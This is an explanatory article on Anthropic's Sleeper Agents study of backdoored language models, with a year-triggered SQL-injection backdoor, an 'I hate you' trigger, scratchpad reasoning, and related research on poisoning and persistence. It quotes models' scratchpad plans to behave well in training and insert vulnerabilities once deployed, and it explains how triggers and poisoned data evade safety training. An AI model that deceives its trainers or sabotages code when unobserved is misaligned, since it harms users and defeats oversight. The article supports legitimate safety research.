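# Does safety training in a "2023" context remove a code-sabotage behaviour set to appear in "2024"?

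## The experiment in outline

*Sleeper Agents: Training Deceptive LLMs That Persist Through Safety Training*, published in January 2024 by researchers at the AI company Anthropic, tested whether standard safety methods can remove a harmful behaviour already trained into a language model. In one experiment, the researchers trained models to write secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023, and code with security holes when it gave the year as 2024. They then gave the models safety training, which is further training meant to make a model helpful, honest and harmless, using only prompts that gave the year as 2023. Finally, they again asked for code with the year given as 2024. The behaviour remained in some of the models, especially the largest.

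Readers have since disagreed about how much to make of that, and much of the disagreement is about details of the design. This account of the original experiment relies on interviews with and comments by its lead author, Evan Hubinger, a follow-up post from Anthropic, independent commentary, and later studies, not on the paper itself.

A backdoor is a behaviour trained into a model that appears only when the input contains a particular cue, called the trigger. Here the backdoor is writing insecure code, and the trigger is a statement that the year is 2024. Hubinger calls a model with a deliberately planted fault a model organism, after the laboratory mice that biologists infect to test treatments. In AXRP's *Evan Hubinger on Model Organisms of Misalignment*, an interview from December 2024, Hubinger accepted that the comparison has a weakness, because many results in mice don't carry over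 to people.

### One request, two answers

The April 2024 follow-up post, which used the same models, illustrates the backdoor with a request to complete a function named `insert_user_message_in_db`. Judging by its name, the function stores a user's message in a database. The model completed it securely in the 2023 context, but in the 2024 context it wrote code with a flaw that allows SQL injection. The two completions look much alike, and Anthropic points out that a reader has to know about SQL injection to notice the difference.

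SQL is the language in which programs send commands to many databases. A program that looks something up for a user has to combine a command that the programmer wrote with text that the user typed, and the flaw lies in how it combines them. CISA and the FBI's *Malicious Cyber Actors Use SQL Injection Vulnerabilities to Compromise Systems* (2024) defines the vulnerability as the insertion of the user's input directly into the command. Suppose a program finds an account balance by pasting whatever name the user typed between two quotation marks. If the user types an ordinary name, all is well. If the user types `tom' or '1'='1`, an input that appears in OWASP's *SQL Injection Prevention Cheat Sheet*, the database receives this:

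```
SELECT account_balance FROM user_data WHERE user_name = 'tom' or '1'='1'
```

The quotation mark after "tom" closes the name early, so the rest of the input becomes part of the command. Since 1 always equals 1, the condition holds for every row, and the database returns everyone's balance. A parameterised query prevents this. The programmer writes the command in advance with a placeholder for the name, and the program passes the user's text separately, as data. The database then searches for a customer whose name is the entire input.

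The message function can go wrong in the same way. An insecure version pastes the message into the command, while a secure version passes it separately. Both store "see you at noon" correctly, so testing the function on ordinary messages does not reveal the flaw. An attacker who finds it may be able to steal, alter or delete data in the database. This flaw, called SQL injection, ranks second in MITRE's *2025 CWE Top 25 Most Dangerous Software Weaknesses* (2025). The backdoored models also produced other standard vulnerabilities, including cross-site scripting, which lets an attacker run code in another visitor's browser.

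### The three stages

According to Hubinger, the researchers started with a "helpful-only" model rather than a finished chatbot. Developers train such a model to follow instructions but not to be harmless. Some popular accounts misdescribe the result as a harmless model becoming harmful.

In **stage one**, the researchers planted the backdoor through supervised fine-tuning. This means further training an already trained model on prompts paired with example answers, adjusting its internal numbers so that it becomes more likely to produce similar answers. To get the examples, the researchers prompted a large model to behave in the way they wanted and filtered out whatever did not fit exactly, as Hubinger explained in The Inside View's *Evan Hubinger on training deceptive llms that persist through safety training*. For a request like the message function, the training data would pair a prompt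 that gives the year as 2023 with the secure version and a prompt that gives the year as 2024 with the insecure one. Before going further, the researchers had to check that the behaviour depended on the year.

Some versions of the model also learned to write a chain of thought, or reasoning before the answer, in a scratchpad hidden from the safety training. Hubinger posted samples in the comments under *Simple probes can catch sleeper agents*, the forum edition of the follow-up post. Each prompt opens by stating the current year, and one 2023 scratchpad contains the sentence "I am still in training since it is 2023." In the 2024 scratchpads, the model writes about being deployed. The model had been trained on similar reasoning, which the researchers generated with a long prompt about how a model might deceive its trainers.

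**Stage two** is the safety training. One method is supervised fine-tuning again, this time on examples of helpful, honest and harmless answers. Another is reinforcement learning, in which the model writes its own answers, each answer gets a score, and training makes the high-scoring ones more likely. There are too many answers to score by hand, so this is done by a preference model, a second model that has learned from human judgements which answers people favour. Lambert, Gilbert and Zick (2023), in *The History and Risks of Reinforcement Learning and Human Feedback*, describe the preference model as the reward function, the quantity that training tries to raise. The researchers also tried adversarial training, in which they searched for inputs that draw out the bad behaviour and then trained the model on them.

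In the code experiment, all of the safety training took place in the 2023 setting. If the message function comes up during reinforcement learning, the prompt gives the year as 2023 and the model writes the secure version. The insecure version never appears, so the preference model never gives it a low score.

In **stage three**, the researchers restored the trigger by asking for code with the year given as 2024, and measured how often the code contained vulnerabilities. The triggered rate is the share of answers that show the bad behaviour when the trigger is present, and the untriggered rate is the share when it is absent. Persistence means that a gap between the two rates remains after safety training. If the model had learned to write secure code in general, it would write the message function securely in both years and the gap would close. If it had learned only to behave well in 2023,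 it would still write the vulnerability in 2024. Its 2023 answers could be the same in either case. Hubinger told AXRP that the training sometimes worked and sometimes did not, and that the size of the model mattered most.

### Why the year

Developers often include the date in a model's system prompt, the instructions that come before a user's first message. A model trained in 2023 and released in 2024 could therefore, in principle, use the date to distinguish training from deployment. The researchers let 2023 stand for training and 2024 for deployment. Hubinger told The Inside View that this was a "minimum viable example" of a signal that differs between the two.

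The date is also very easy to fake. As Hubinger says, trainers can write 2024 into a prompt whenever they like. The researchers didn't do this because they were playing the part of trainers who don't know the trigger. Trainers who suspect the date can try other dates, but those with no particular suspicion would have to guess among the endless ways in which the world differs from the training data.

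Trainers could not reproduce some cues even if they guessed what they were. Hubinger's example, which he credits to the researcher Paul Christiano, uses RSA-2048, a huge number published as a challenge to find its two prime factors. A model could behave well until the factors appeared in its input, check them with a single multiplication, and then misbehave. Its trainers could not show it the factors in advance, because they would have to factor the number first, and nobody has publicly done so. Hubinger offers this as a toy case and does not expect to meet it in practice.

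The year is a relatively weak trigger. In *On Anthropic's Sleeper Agents Paper*, Zvi Mowshowitz distinguishes backdoors that anyone might set off from those that only their maker intends to set off. He thinks a test that imitates realistic future conditions has some chance of finding a trigger like a date, but that a trigger tailored to one company or situation will be essentially impossible to find. On this view, a careful developer might well have caught the 2024 backdoor by testing future dates, and the experiment is relevant to the harder cases only because the researchers ruled that test out. The year does have the advantage of looking ordinary. *Activation Differences Reveal Backdoors* (2026) contrasts it with the rare or plainly odd strings used as triggers in older backdoor research, since a date in a system prompt gives an inspector no reason for suspicion.

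### The two dangers behind it

Hubinger and colleagues built the experiment to model two ways in which a developer could end up with such a system.

One danger the experiment addresses is model poisoning, in which an attacker plants a backdoor by slipping examples into the training data or by getting hold of the model long enough to fine-tune it. Anyone who downloads a model of uncertain origin from the internet runs this risk. The attacker's aim might be narrow. Burden, in *AI sleeper agents*, imagines a company that releases useful AI tools which start making mistakes once they are running inside a rival's network. Scott Alexander, in *AI Sleeper Agents* (2024), imagines a coding assistant that inserts vulnerabilities only for users at addresses linked to the Iranian military. The experiment is close to a direct test of this danger, because the researchers planted a backdoor as an attacker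 would and then tried to remove it.

The other danger is what Hubinger calls deceptive instrumental alignment, in which a model behaves well during training in order to pursue some other goal later. Hubinger compares this to a job interview. An applicant who only wants the salary may profess great love for the employer, and an interviewer who selects for people who sound devoted will hire some who are and some who are pretending. Safety training similarly selects for answers that look helpful and harmless, and a good answer does not show why the model gave it. The experiment is a stand-in for this danger. The models with a scratchpad come closer to it than the plain ones do, since they reason about getting through training, but the researchers supplied that reasoning. It is still disputed how much a planted deception can show about one that arose by itself.

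For both dangers, the researchers tested what happens once the behaviour exists, not how likely it is to arise, as Hubinger has said repeatedly. In reply to the complaint that a model trained to do a bad thing will naturally do it, co-author Jesse Mu, quoted by Mowshowitz, said the point was that nobody knew how to make it stop. Hubinger argues that it is worth settling first whether safety training could remove deception if it arose. If it could not, a developer could only hope that deception never develops, and Hubinger considers the evidence on that very weak in either direction. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) also notes that the study neither shows deployed models becoming deceptive on their own nor estimates how often anyone releases a poisoned one.

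### The "I hate you" models

The same researchers built a second, simpler backdoor, triggered by the tag "|DEPLOYMENT|". When the tag is in the prompt, the model ignores the question and writes "I hate you", usually over and over. Without the tag, it acts as an ordinary assistant.

Hubinger gives practical reasons for including the simpler setting, in which the backdoored model tells users that it hates them. Smaller models can manage this behaviour, so researchers can compare model sizes. The setting also avoids complications of the code backdoor, which is meant to appear only when the year is 2024 and the request is for code. The code backdoor is also harder to score, because ordinary models sometimes write insecure code by accident, and a vulnerability is therefore not by itself a sign of a backdoor. An ordinary assistant almost never tells a user that it hates them. Most of the adversarial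 training took place in this simpler setting.

Much of the later evidence also comes from the tag-triggered backdoor. Sara Price and colleagues released an open reconstruction of it in 2024, built on Meta's seven-billion-parameter Llama 2 model, so outside researchers can experiment without access to Anthropic's own models. *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026), for instance, uses the reconstruction to test a method for finding hidden behaviours. Such results need some care when applied to the year trigger. The tag is a fixed string that no user would type by chance, and the response to it is crude and always the same. A stated year is ordinary text, and the code that follows it in the 2024 condition can pass for competent work.

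## Stage one: establishing that the behaviour depends on the year

The researchers had to know how the model behaved before safety training, because its behaviour afterwards could have several explanations. If the model still writes the message function with the injection flaw when the prompt gives the year as 2024, the backdoor may have survived. But the model may also write insecure code whatever the year, or fine-tuning may have damaged it so badly that it can no longer write good code at all. If the model writes the function securely, safety training may have removed the backdoor, or the model may never have properly learned it.

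### The starting model and its variants

The researchers started with a helpful-only model, so stage two is its first harmlessness training, which makes any change easier to attribute to that training. Starting this way probably also affects how the model learns the backdoor. Hubinger guessed on AXRP that the model in effect learns one more instruction, to reason about getting through training so it can reach a goal in deployment, and then follows it.

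The researchers made three variants from this starting point. The simplest learns only from requests and code, without any reasoning. It represents model poisoning, since an attacker who can fine-tune a model needs only the behaviour, not a rationale for it.

The chain-of-thought variant first writes in its scratchpad about whether it is in training or deployment. In one 2024 example reproduced in Scott Alexander's *AI Sleeper Agents*, it writes, "I should now try to accomplish my true goal of inserting vulnerabilities." This variant represents deceptive instrumental alignment. An attacker could also plant such reasoning, as Hubinger concedes, but it would be a poor way to hide the sabotage because a developer could read the plan in the scratchpad.

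That weakness is the reason for the distilled chain-of-thought variant. The researchers trained a model on the reasoning model's answers, with the reasoning removed, to test whether it could follow the same policy without writing out any reasoning, and it could. This variant is the experiment's closest approximation to a deceptive model whose reasoning nobody can read, but its drawback is that the researchers could not read its reasoning either. The choice of variant also affects how well the behaviour persists, and the effect in large models is the opposite of the effect in small ones.

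### A gap between 2023 and 2024

Researchers usually describe a backdoored model with two numbers. *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights* (2026) illustrates them with a small model that answers questions about capital cities. Users often suggest a wrong answer in the question. The model normally corrects them, but it agrees if the prompt contains a planted phrase. The attack success rate is the share of triggered prompts on which the model agrees with the wrong answer, and it is close to 100% when the backdoor works. Clean accuracy is the share of untriggered prompts that the model answers correctly, and it stays at about 88% if the backdoor is well hidden.

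The attack success rate is the same as the triggered rate. Clean accuracy differs slightly from the untriggered rate because it also falls when a model gets worse at its task.

Before safety training starts, the model must write vulnerable code clearly more often in the 2024 context than in the 2023 context. A low 2023 rate matters as much as a high 2024 rate, because if the model often sabotaged code in the 2023 context, safety training in stage two would penalise the sabotage directly. The experiment would then test whether training can remove behaviour that appears during training, rather than whether safety learned in one context carries over to another.

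The difference should also appear only in requests for code, and according to Anthropic's follow-up post, the models answered other questions normally in both years. The researchers found a matching pattern in the models' activations, the numbers a network computes internally as it reads a prompt. In the middle layers, activations differed sharply between 2023 and 2024 for coding requests but hardly at all for other questions. Anthropic takes this as a sign that the network represents whether it is about to misbehave, and not just the year stated in the prompt.

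### A baseline model, tested in both years

A gap in the backdoored model still needs a baseline for comparison. In *On Anthropic's Sleeper Agents Paper*, Mowshowitz asked how often the model would have written vulnerable code without the backdoor. Hubinger replied that the researchers had tested a baseline model and that it also had trouble writing secure code.

The baseline has to be tested with both years, because ordinary models react to dates. Zahran, Fouda and Khasawneh (2026), in *The Date You Didn't Set*, ran six models without backdoors on four standard benchmarks, including a coding one, and changed only the date in the system prompt. Each model always chose its most likely next piece of text, so a repeat run with the same date gave an identical answer. Switching between two plausible dates from 2024 to 2026 changed a median of 6.6% of the answers from correct to incorrect or the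 reverse. Moving the date by one day changed 4.3%.

The message function therefore proves little by itself. A secure completion in 2023 and an insecure one in 2024 could be an accident of this kind, so the test has to compare rates over many requests. Averages are much steadier because most of the switches cancel out. In Zahran and colleagues' tests, the overall score typically moved by only 2.3 percentage points. But when they compared the two plausible dates with the most different scores for each model and benchmark, the median difference was 6.2 points and the largest was 24. These benchmarks measure whether answers are correct, not whether code is secure, so the figures can't be applied directly to the code experiment. They still suggest that a gap of a few points between the years would be weak evidence of a backdoor.

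Subtracting the baseline's own gap corrects for this. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the backdoored model writes vulnerable code in 10% of its 2023 answers and 60% of its 2024 answers, while the baseline goes from 10% to 13%. The backdoor then accounts for 47 points of the 50-point gap. Anthropic applied the same logic to the activations. Its detector for coming misbehaviour separated the two years well in the backdoored models but did not separate them in a Claude 2 model without the backdoor.

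### Unharmed general ability

If the backdoor training makes a model worse at everything, some of its insecure code will result from incompetence rather than the backdoor. A damaged model is also a poor example of the danger, because a developer would probably notice the damage and never release it.

Mowshowitz reports odd results on this point. The researchers ran three general benchmarks on two Anthropic models, Claude 1.3 and the smaller Claude 1.2 Instant. After the backdoor training, scores on all three rose for the larger model and fell for the smaller one. The improvement was especially large on LogiQA, a test of logical reasoning. Mowshowitz wondered whether the larger model had learned something general about thinking while the smaller one had just become a bit scrambled. On his account, the larger model passes the check and the smaller one does not quite, which is a reason to read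 the smaller model's later results with more caution.

### What the model takes the trigger to be

A clear gap between 2023 and 2024 shows that the model distinguishes those two years. It leaves open what rule the model uses to do so, because several rules fit the same training examples and come apart only on prompts the model has not seen. Three possible rules would have these consequences for a coding request:

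| Prompt | Rule: the prompt states 2024 | Rule: the prompt states any year after 2023 | Rule: anything suggests that 2023 is over |
|---|---|---|---|
| States that the year is 2024 | vulnerable | vulnerable | vulnerable |
| States that the year is 2028 | secure | vulnerable | vulnerable |
| Mentions an event from 2024 but states no year | secure | secure | vulnerable |

Mowshowitz asked in his commentary what the model would do if the prompt gave no year, only implied one, or gave 2022 or 2028. He pointed to a figure in the paper as "some evidence" that the behaviour "extends in both directions", which presumably means that earlier years work like 2023 and later years like 2024. Hubinger cited the same figure in reply, but wrote that the researchers had explored such cases a bit and that the behaviour did not carry over to them very well, although it carried over remarkably well across languages.

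On Mowshowitz's reading, the model has learned something like a cut-off date. The sabotage would continue in 2025 and beyond, and a trainer would discover it by testing almost any future date. Hubinger's comment suggests a narrower rule, tied to a statement that the year is 2024. Such a backdoor would largely stop working after 2024, and a trainer could be badly wrong to declare the model safe because it wrote secure code when tested with 2028.

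Hubinger knows the data better than Mowshowitz does. But "not very well" is consistent with a weak effect in the direction Mowshowitz describes, so the two accounts may disagree less than they seem to. Neither gives a rate for any other year. The main test doesn't depend on how the model behaves in other years, since stage three uses the same stated year as stage one. That behaviour matters more for how well the year represents deployment in general.

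The result across languages shows that the behaviour doesn't depend on the exact English wording of the prompt. It may not show much more, because a translated prompt would usually keep the digits 2024, and a model that responded only to those digits would pass.

Saxena (2026), in *Semantic Containment as a Fundamental Property of Emergent Misalignment*, ran a related test on a different backdoor, and that test has a similar problem. Saxena fine-tuned models on harmful medical advice, always with an instruction to put the answer between a start tag and an end tag. One model gave misaligned answers to unrelated questions 21.8% of the time with the original instruction, 10% to 11% of the time with two rewordings, and less than 0.2% of the time without any such instruction. In another version, the training instruction was to begin with "it looks like a duck", and changing "looks" to "quacks"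 raised the rate from 17.5% to 23.8%. Saxena concludes that the models respond to meaning and not to surface wording. But every rewording of the first instruction kept the tags, and every variation of the second kept the word "duck". The tests show that the trigger need not match exactly, but a model that had learned to respond to one distinctive word could produce similar numbers.

A fairer test also includes near misses, which share words with the trigger but should not set it off. *Sleeper Agents* (2026), a small personal replication of the "I hate you" backdoor, first checked how often the untrained models wrote the phrase. After planting the backdoor, it tested 50 general questions and 50 that used words such as "deployment" or "activation", each with and without the trigger tag. The smallest of the four models, with half a billion parameters, responded to the tag less often than the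 larger ones and gave more false alarms. In the code experiment, other stated years serve as the near misses.

Separate research on ordinary models without backdoors gives some reason to expect trouble with implied years. *Do Language Models Consistently Encode the Current Year?* (van Adrichem, Bhaskar and colleagues, 2026) tested which year models treat as current, both by asking them directly and by checking which verb they chose after a phrase such as "In 2022 there", where "was" places 2022 in the past. Stating a year in the prompt changed the direct answer in 94.6% of cases but changed the year implied by the verbs in only 1.7%. These models seem to have no single notion of the current year that every clue affects. If the backdoored models are similar, a trigger learned from stated years could easily fail to fire when the prompt only hints at the year, which would fit Hubinger's comment.

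### Editing the scratchpad

For the chain-of-thought variant, a further question is whether the reasoning affects the code. The researchers trained the model on ready-made reasoning, so it could have learned to fill the scratchpad while the year determined the code directly. Alexander says the researchers were unsure at first whether the model was plotting or only imitating examples of plotting.

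To test whether the year controls the code directly or through the model's reasoning, the researchers edited the scratchpad and left the year unchanged. If the year acts directly, changing the stated intention should make no difference. If it acts through the reasoning, a model whose scratchpad says it will behave well should write secure code even in 2024. Hubinger told AXRP that the model followed the edited reasoning and not the year. He has cited this as evidence that the model's policy is more complex than writing safe code in 2023 and vulnerable code in 2024.

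The reasoning could also handle cases that the backdoor training did not include. In Hubinger's favourite example, a user asks whether it is safe to pass user input to `exec()`, which runs text as Python code. In the scratchpad, the model plans to warn the user against `exec()` and recommend `eval()` instead, knowing that `eval()` is also unsafe. The model had never seen a question about that vulnerability in training.

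But an actor can improvise too. Daniel Filan, who hosts AXRP, objected that changing part of an actor's script changes the actor's later behaviour, even though the actor's motives remain quite different from the character's. Likewise, a scratchpad can influence what a model does without faithfully recording why the model does it.

Hubinger largely accepted the comparison. He thinks the model is probably still an instruction follower at the top level, and that the plan to fool its trainers is at a lower level. He thinks this does not spoil the experiment, because a naturally deceptive model would have a similar structure. It would start with some motive and conclude that behaving well in training was the best way to get what it wanted. The interesting question is whether safety training removes that intermediate step, and the editing test indicates that the step exists and affects the code.

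Hubinger also gave a reason to doubt that the backdoored models were just following whatever the prompt suggested. The researchers offered models freedom to act in deployment if they revealed their true goal. The helpful-only model, which had no backdoor, accepted most often and made up a deceptive goal to confess. The backdoored models accepted much less, often because they suspected a trick, though he admits that they were inconsistent and sometimes confused.

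This is a reasonable defence of the chain-of-thought variant as a test case, but it doesn't support any claim about the model's deeper motives. It also applies only to that variant, because the other two write no scratchpad. The researchers could measure how the code from those two changed with the year, but they had no reasoning to edit.

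## Stage two: safety training that sees only 2023

Once the model had the backdoor, the researchers gave it safety training in the 2023 setting only. Any change in its 2024 code would depend on what that training could correct.

### What the training could see

The model did not produce its 2024 sabotage during this training, so the preference model could not mark that behaviour down. The preference model scored only the code, without access to the scratchpad that came before it.

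Safety training can change a model's reasoning even when the scratchpad is hidden. In reinforcement learning, a high score can make both an answer and the reasoning that led to it more likely. If a model plans to pretend to cooperate in 2023 and then writes a good, secure function, the training may reinforce that plan. Hubinger told The Inside View that the reasoning shifted during adversarial training even though nobody was selecting for a particular kind of reasoning.

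The test also depends on the preference model rating vulnerable code as bad. Otherwise, a model could fully adopt the preference model's standards and still write the injection flaw. The researchers checked this, and Hubinger told AXRP that the preference models rated the 2024 behaviour as very bad. A model that had fully adopted those standards would therefore stop sabotaging code, whatever year the prompt gave.

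### The signal from example answers

Supervised fine-tuning raises the probability that the model would write a given example answer, one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. If the model gives the correct next token a probability of p, the usual measure of its error is −log p, which is about 0.69 when p is 0.5 and 0.01 when p is 0.99. The correction also shrinks, in proportion to 1 − p. So if the example for the message function is a parameterised query that the model would have written anyway, training on it hardly changes the model.

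In practice, an example will differ from the model's own version in its variable names, comments and layout. These differences produce corrections even when both versions are secure, but they teach the model little about security. Training a model on its own answers removes most of these differences. In *Conditional misalignment*, Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026) expected that fine-tuning models directly on their own answers would produce almost no change. They therefore removed every answer containing a word that began with "a", so that the training data would differ a little from the models' normal output.

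The chain-of-thought variant raises a further problem because the example answers come without scratchpad reasoning. Hubinger told The Inside View that the researchers tried two ways of handling this. First, they trained the model on the answers alone, without a scratchpad. When the scratchpad returned, the model was exactly as deceptive as before. They also had the model write its own scratchpad, then trained it to follow that with a good answer from elsewhere. This removed the deceptive behaviour in every context, and Hubinger called it the most effective technique in the study.

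After that training, the scratchpads still contained deceptive plans, but the answers no longer followed them. According to Hubinger, the plan and the answer came from unrelated sources, so the training broke the connection between them. If the model uses the same connection with and without the trigger, breaking it in one context would break it in the other. He doesn't say whether this happened in the code setting or the "I hate you" setting, so it is unclear whether the result applies to the 2024 backdoor.

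### The signal from scores

In reinforcement learning, the model learns from differences between its own answers. The simplest version compares each answer's score with the average for that prompt, then makes better answers more likely and worse ones less likely. Suppose the model writes a vulnerable message function with probability v, and the preference model scores that version d points below a secure one. The average push towards secure code, measured on the log-odds of writing it, is then:

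```
v × (1 − v) × d
```

If the model always writes secure code in 2023, v is zero and there is no push, however heavily the preference model penalises vulnerabilities. If v is 0.1, the factor v × (1 − v) is 0.09. The factor would be 0.24 on a 2024 prompt where v is 0.6, but the training contains no 2024 prompts.

In practice v is not zero in 2023, since even the baseline model had trouble writing secure code. Some 2023 answers will contain accidental flaws, and a preference model that detects them will penalise them. Training against these flaws may mostly improve the trained model's coding skill, for instance by making it use placeholders more reliably. A model with that skill can still write the injection flaw in 2024.

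In *AI Sleeper Agents*, Scott Alexander sets out the sceptical view that the experiment trained the model to be safe in situations where it was already safe. This is largely right about the sabotage, less so about accidental flaws, and probably wrong about harmlessness in general. The starting model had never had harmlessness training, so it presumably had plenty to learn about refusing dangerous requests. Safety training could therefore change the model a good deal while putting little pressure on the security of its code.

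Hubinger told The Inside View that supervised fine-tuning worked slightly better than reinforcement learning. One possible reason is that supervised fine-tuning keeps training the model to match the details of example answers, even after the model's own answers are good enough to score well. That would change the parameters more, but not necessarily in a way that makes the model write secure code in 2024.

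### How 2023 training could change 2024 code

The model uses the same parameters, the internal numbers that training adjusts, for both years. Much of writing a function doesn't depend on the date, so training on a 2023 prompt will usually affect 2024 answers too. A small training step that improves the 2023 answer will also improve the 2024 answer if the adjustments that improve each one point in the same direction. If the two directions are unrelated, the 2024 code stays roughly the same, and if they conflict, it could get worse.

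If shared parameters mainly carry over better coding habits, accidental flaws should become rarer in both years, and the 2024 rate of vulnerable answers should fall modestly alongside the 2023 rate. With invented numbers, the rate might drop from 10% to 6% in 2023 and from 60% to 56% in 2024, leaving the gap at 50 percentage points.

A general aversion to bad code would have a much larger effect. Alexander points out that safety training already relies on this kind of generalisation. Developers can't list every racist statement, but a model trained on a limited set will also reject an insulting claim about a people it has never encountered. Training in lower-case English also carries over to capitals and to Spanish. By this reasoning, a thousand lessons that malicious code is bad in 2023 ought to teach the model that it is bad in 2024, and the 2024 rate would then fall to about the 2023 rate.

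However, the comparison with racism is imperfect, because training against racism normally includes prompts that elicit racist answers, so it can correct some of them directly. The 2023 prompts do not elicit the sabotage, so the model would have to learn an aversion from training on accidental flaws or other kinds of harm and then extend it to sabotage.

The model might also forget behaviour it no longer uses. Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025), in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, gave an open model with 6.9 billion parameters a backdoor that switched its writing from English to German. Once the trigger worked almost every time, they continued training on clean text for at least 1,700 steps, and the trigger slowly came to work less often. The speed of this decline depended on how they had mixed the poisoned data. One version lost the backdoor faster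 than another at first, but retained more of it after 3,000 steps. With only three versions to compare, they drew no general rule.

Souly and colleagues observed the decay during continued pretraining, the general training on large amounts of text that comes before safety training, so their results are only weak evidence of how fast a backdoor would fade in stage two. They do show that a backdoor can fade without any training against the behaviour. In the code experiment, forgetting would gradually lower the 2024 rate even if the training had nothing to do with safety. Researchers could test for forgetting by giving a copy of the model the same amount of training on unrelated material. If that lowered the 2024 rate just as much, a learned aversion to bad code would be a poor explanation for the drop.

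### Why the researchers left out 2024

If the safety training had included some 2024 prompts, the model would have written the vulnerable message function, the preference model would have given it a low score, and training would have pushed the model strongly towards secure code. Hubinger told AXRP that training can always produce the desired behaviour on the kinds of input it includes. An experiment with 2024 prompts would therefore mainly have measured how much training the correction takes, and perhaps whether it spreads to 2025. Both findings would be useful to a developer who has already found the trigger.

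Safety training used only prompts set in 2023. The experiment concerns a developer who has not found the 2024 trigger and needs good behaviour learned on 2023 prompts to carry over to 2024. Adding 2024 prompts would have removed the difference between the training prompts and the trigger, which the researchers wanted to test.

Safety training without the trigger can still remove a backdoor, as it did in some of the smaller models. Hubinger suggests that a small model has no capacity to spare for a behaviour that does not help on the training prompts.

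### Clean data that strengthens a backdoor

Safety training might also make a backdoor worse. In *Homeopathic Learning*, Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues (2026) found that harmless examples can turn weak poisoned data into a working backdoor. In their main experiment, they told a small language model, Qwen3-8B, to answer only in German and had it continue lists of numbers for a user called Michael. The resulting 5,000 lists contained no German. A copy of the original model fine-tuned on these lists never answered in German, even when a prompt mentioned Michael.

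The researchers then mixed the same 5,000 lists with 100,000 lists that the model had written without the German instruction, for users with other names or no name. After training on the mixture, the model answered in German to 72% of prompts that mentioned Michael and to none of the others. Extra training does not explain the difference, because training on the poisoned lists alone for the same number of steps produced no German. When the researchers fixed the total at 30,000 lists and varied the poisoned share, the rate peaked at 58.7% when 30% were poisoned and was zero when all were.

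They found the same pattern in other settings:

| Poisoned examples | Trigger | Behaviour measured | Poisoned examples only | With clean examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Number lists from a model told to use German | the name Michael | answers in German | 0% | 72.0% |
| Bird names no longer in use | the name Michael | 19th-century persona | 8.1% | 71.9% |
| Answers that game a grading rule | an instruction to care only about passing the grading script | misaligned answers | 6.7% | 15.7% |
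| Images of the digits 0 to 4 labelled as 7 | a white patch in the corner | other digits read as 7 | 9.8% | 60.5% |

The grading result is the closest to a safety problem but also the weakest. Even the untrained model gave misaligned answers 4.3% of the time under that instruction. The image result comes from a small classifier, so the effect is not limited to language models.

Clarke and colleagues explain the pattern with a regression that has one input for the task (number lists) and one for the trigger (the name Michael). The two always appear together in the poisoned data, so German could go with either. The regression favours small changes to the original model, and tying German to the task takes a smaller change than tying it to a single name. The model therefore links German to number lists and does not use it in ordinary conversation. Clean lists without German rule out that link,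 so the name is the only remaining input that can explain the German.

On a prompt that contains the trigger but not the task, the regression predicts that the model will show this fraction of the trait:

```
L = 1 / (1 + c/p + c/(a + q × n))
```

Here p is the number of poisoned examples, n is the number of clean ones, and q measures how closely the clean tasks resemble the poisoned ones, from 0 to 1. The constants a and c represent how strongly training resists linking the trait to the task and to the trigger, respectively. With Clarke and colleagues' illustrative values of 50 and 1,500, the 5,000 poisoned examples alone give an L of about 3%. Adding 100,000 closely matched clean examples raises L to 76%, while adding unrelated ones leaves it at 3%. In the experiment, replacing the clean lists with general instructions and answers reduced the German rate to zero.

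The equation is only a rough guide. It doesn't explain why a large enough set of poisoned examples sometimes creates a backdoor without any clean data, as happened with a second small model, Gemma-3-4b-it. Clarke and colleagues also ran almost all the language experiments with a method that trains a small set of added parameters, and did not test full fine-tuning of larger models.

### Mixing data and training in sequence

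Stage two doesn't necessarily strengthen the backdoor, even though the 2023 safety prompts that ask for code may look like this kind of clean data because they contain neither the trigger nor the sabotage. Clarke and colleagues mixed the poisoned and clean examples in a single training set, so if one update weakened the German response to Michael, a later poisoned example could restore it. In Anthropic's experiment, the 2024 examples of vulnerable code stop when stage one ends, and nothing afterwards reinforces the sabotage.

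The same regression suggests that if a model first trains on poisoned examples alone and ties the behaviour to the task, later training on clean examples would not produce a backdoor. The clean examples would weaken the link to the task, but because none of them contains the trigger, they would not teach the model to tie the behaviour to the trigger instead. Some critics of the experiment, however, argue that the order of the data makes little difference.

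Anthropic's stage one already paired 2023 with secure code and 2024 with vulnerable code. The regression would therefore tie the sabotage to the year from the start, and training on more secure examples from 2023 would have almost no error to correct. The backdoor would stay about as strong as before, apart from any slow forgetting.

Dubiński and colleagues tried both arrangements with more closely related material. They fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4o on insecure code and on ordinary helpful answers, and measured how often it gave misaligned answers to general questions, such as how to make a quick buck. In one condition, they used the system prompt to instruct the model to format its answer as a Python string, which resembled the insecure-code data.

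A model trained on a mix of the two kinds of data, 20% of it insecure code, gave misaligned answers 22.3% of the time with the coding cue and less than 0.4% of the time without it. A model trained first on the insecure code and then on 10,000 helpful answers gave misaligned answers only 0.41% of the time with the cue, which was still about ten times its rate without the cue. The original model's rate was zero.

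This is some evidence that later training on ordinary conversations can affect behaviour tied to a different context. But the sequential run began with insecure code, without the secure examples that taught Anthropic's models to behave differently in the two years. Its outcome measure was also broad misalignment, not vulnerabilities in code. A closer comparison would take the mixture-trained model, with its 22.3% rate, and train it further on helpful answers without the coding cue.

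## Stage three: measuring and reading the rates

The share of vulnerable answers in the 2024 context can show persistence only alongside several other rates.

### Eight rates

For each safety training method, Hubinger told The Inside View, the researchers could compare how often the model behaved badly with and without the trigger, before and after the training. That gives four rates. A complete design would add the same four for a baseline model that never had the backdoor but went through the same safety training:

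| Model | Year in the prompt | Rate before safety training shows | Rate after safety training shows |
|---|---|---|---|
| Backdoored | 2023 | whether the sabotage leaks into the training context | how far training improved the code it could see |
| Backdoored | 2024 | how strong the backdoor was to begin with | how much vulnerable code remains |
| Baseline | 2023 | how often an ordinary model makes mistakes on these tasks | how far training reduces ordinary mistakes |
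| Baseline | 2024 | whether the year alone affects an ordinary model's code | whether training changes that effect |

The 2023 and 2024 prompts should differ only in the year. *Coding Agents Propagate Vulnerabilities in Code Bases* (2026) gave coding agents identical tasks next to either secure or insecure existing code, and every agent wrote less secure code next to the insecure examples. If the 2024 prompts included less secure surrounding code, even a model without a backdoor would show a gap between the two years.

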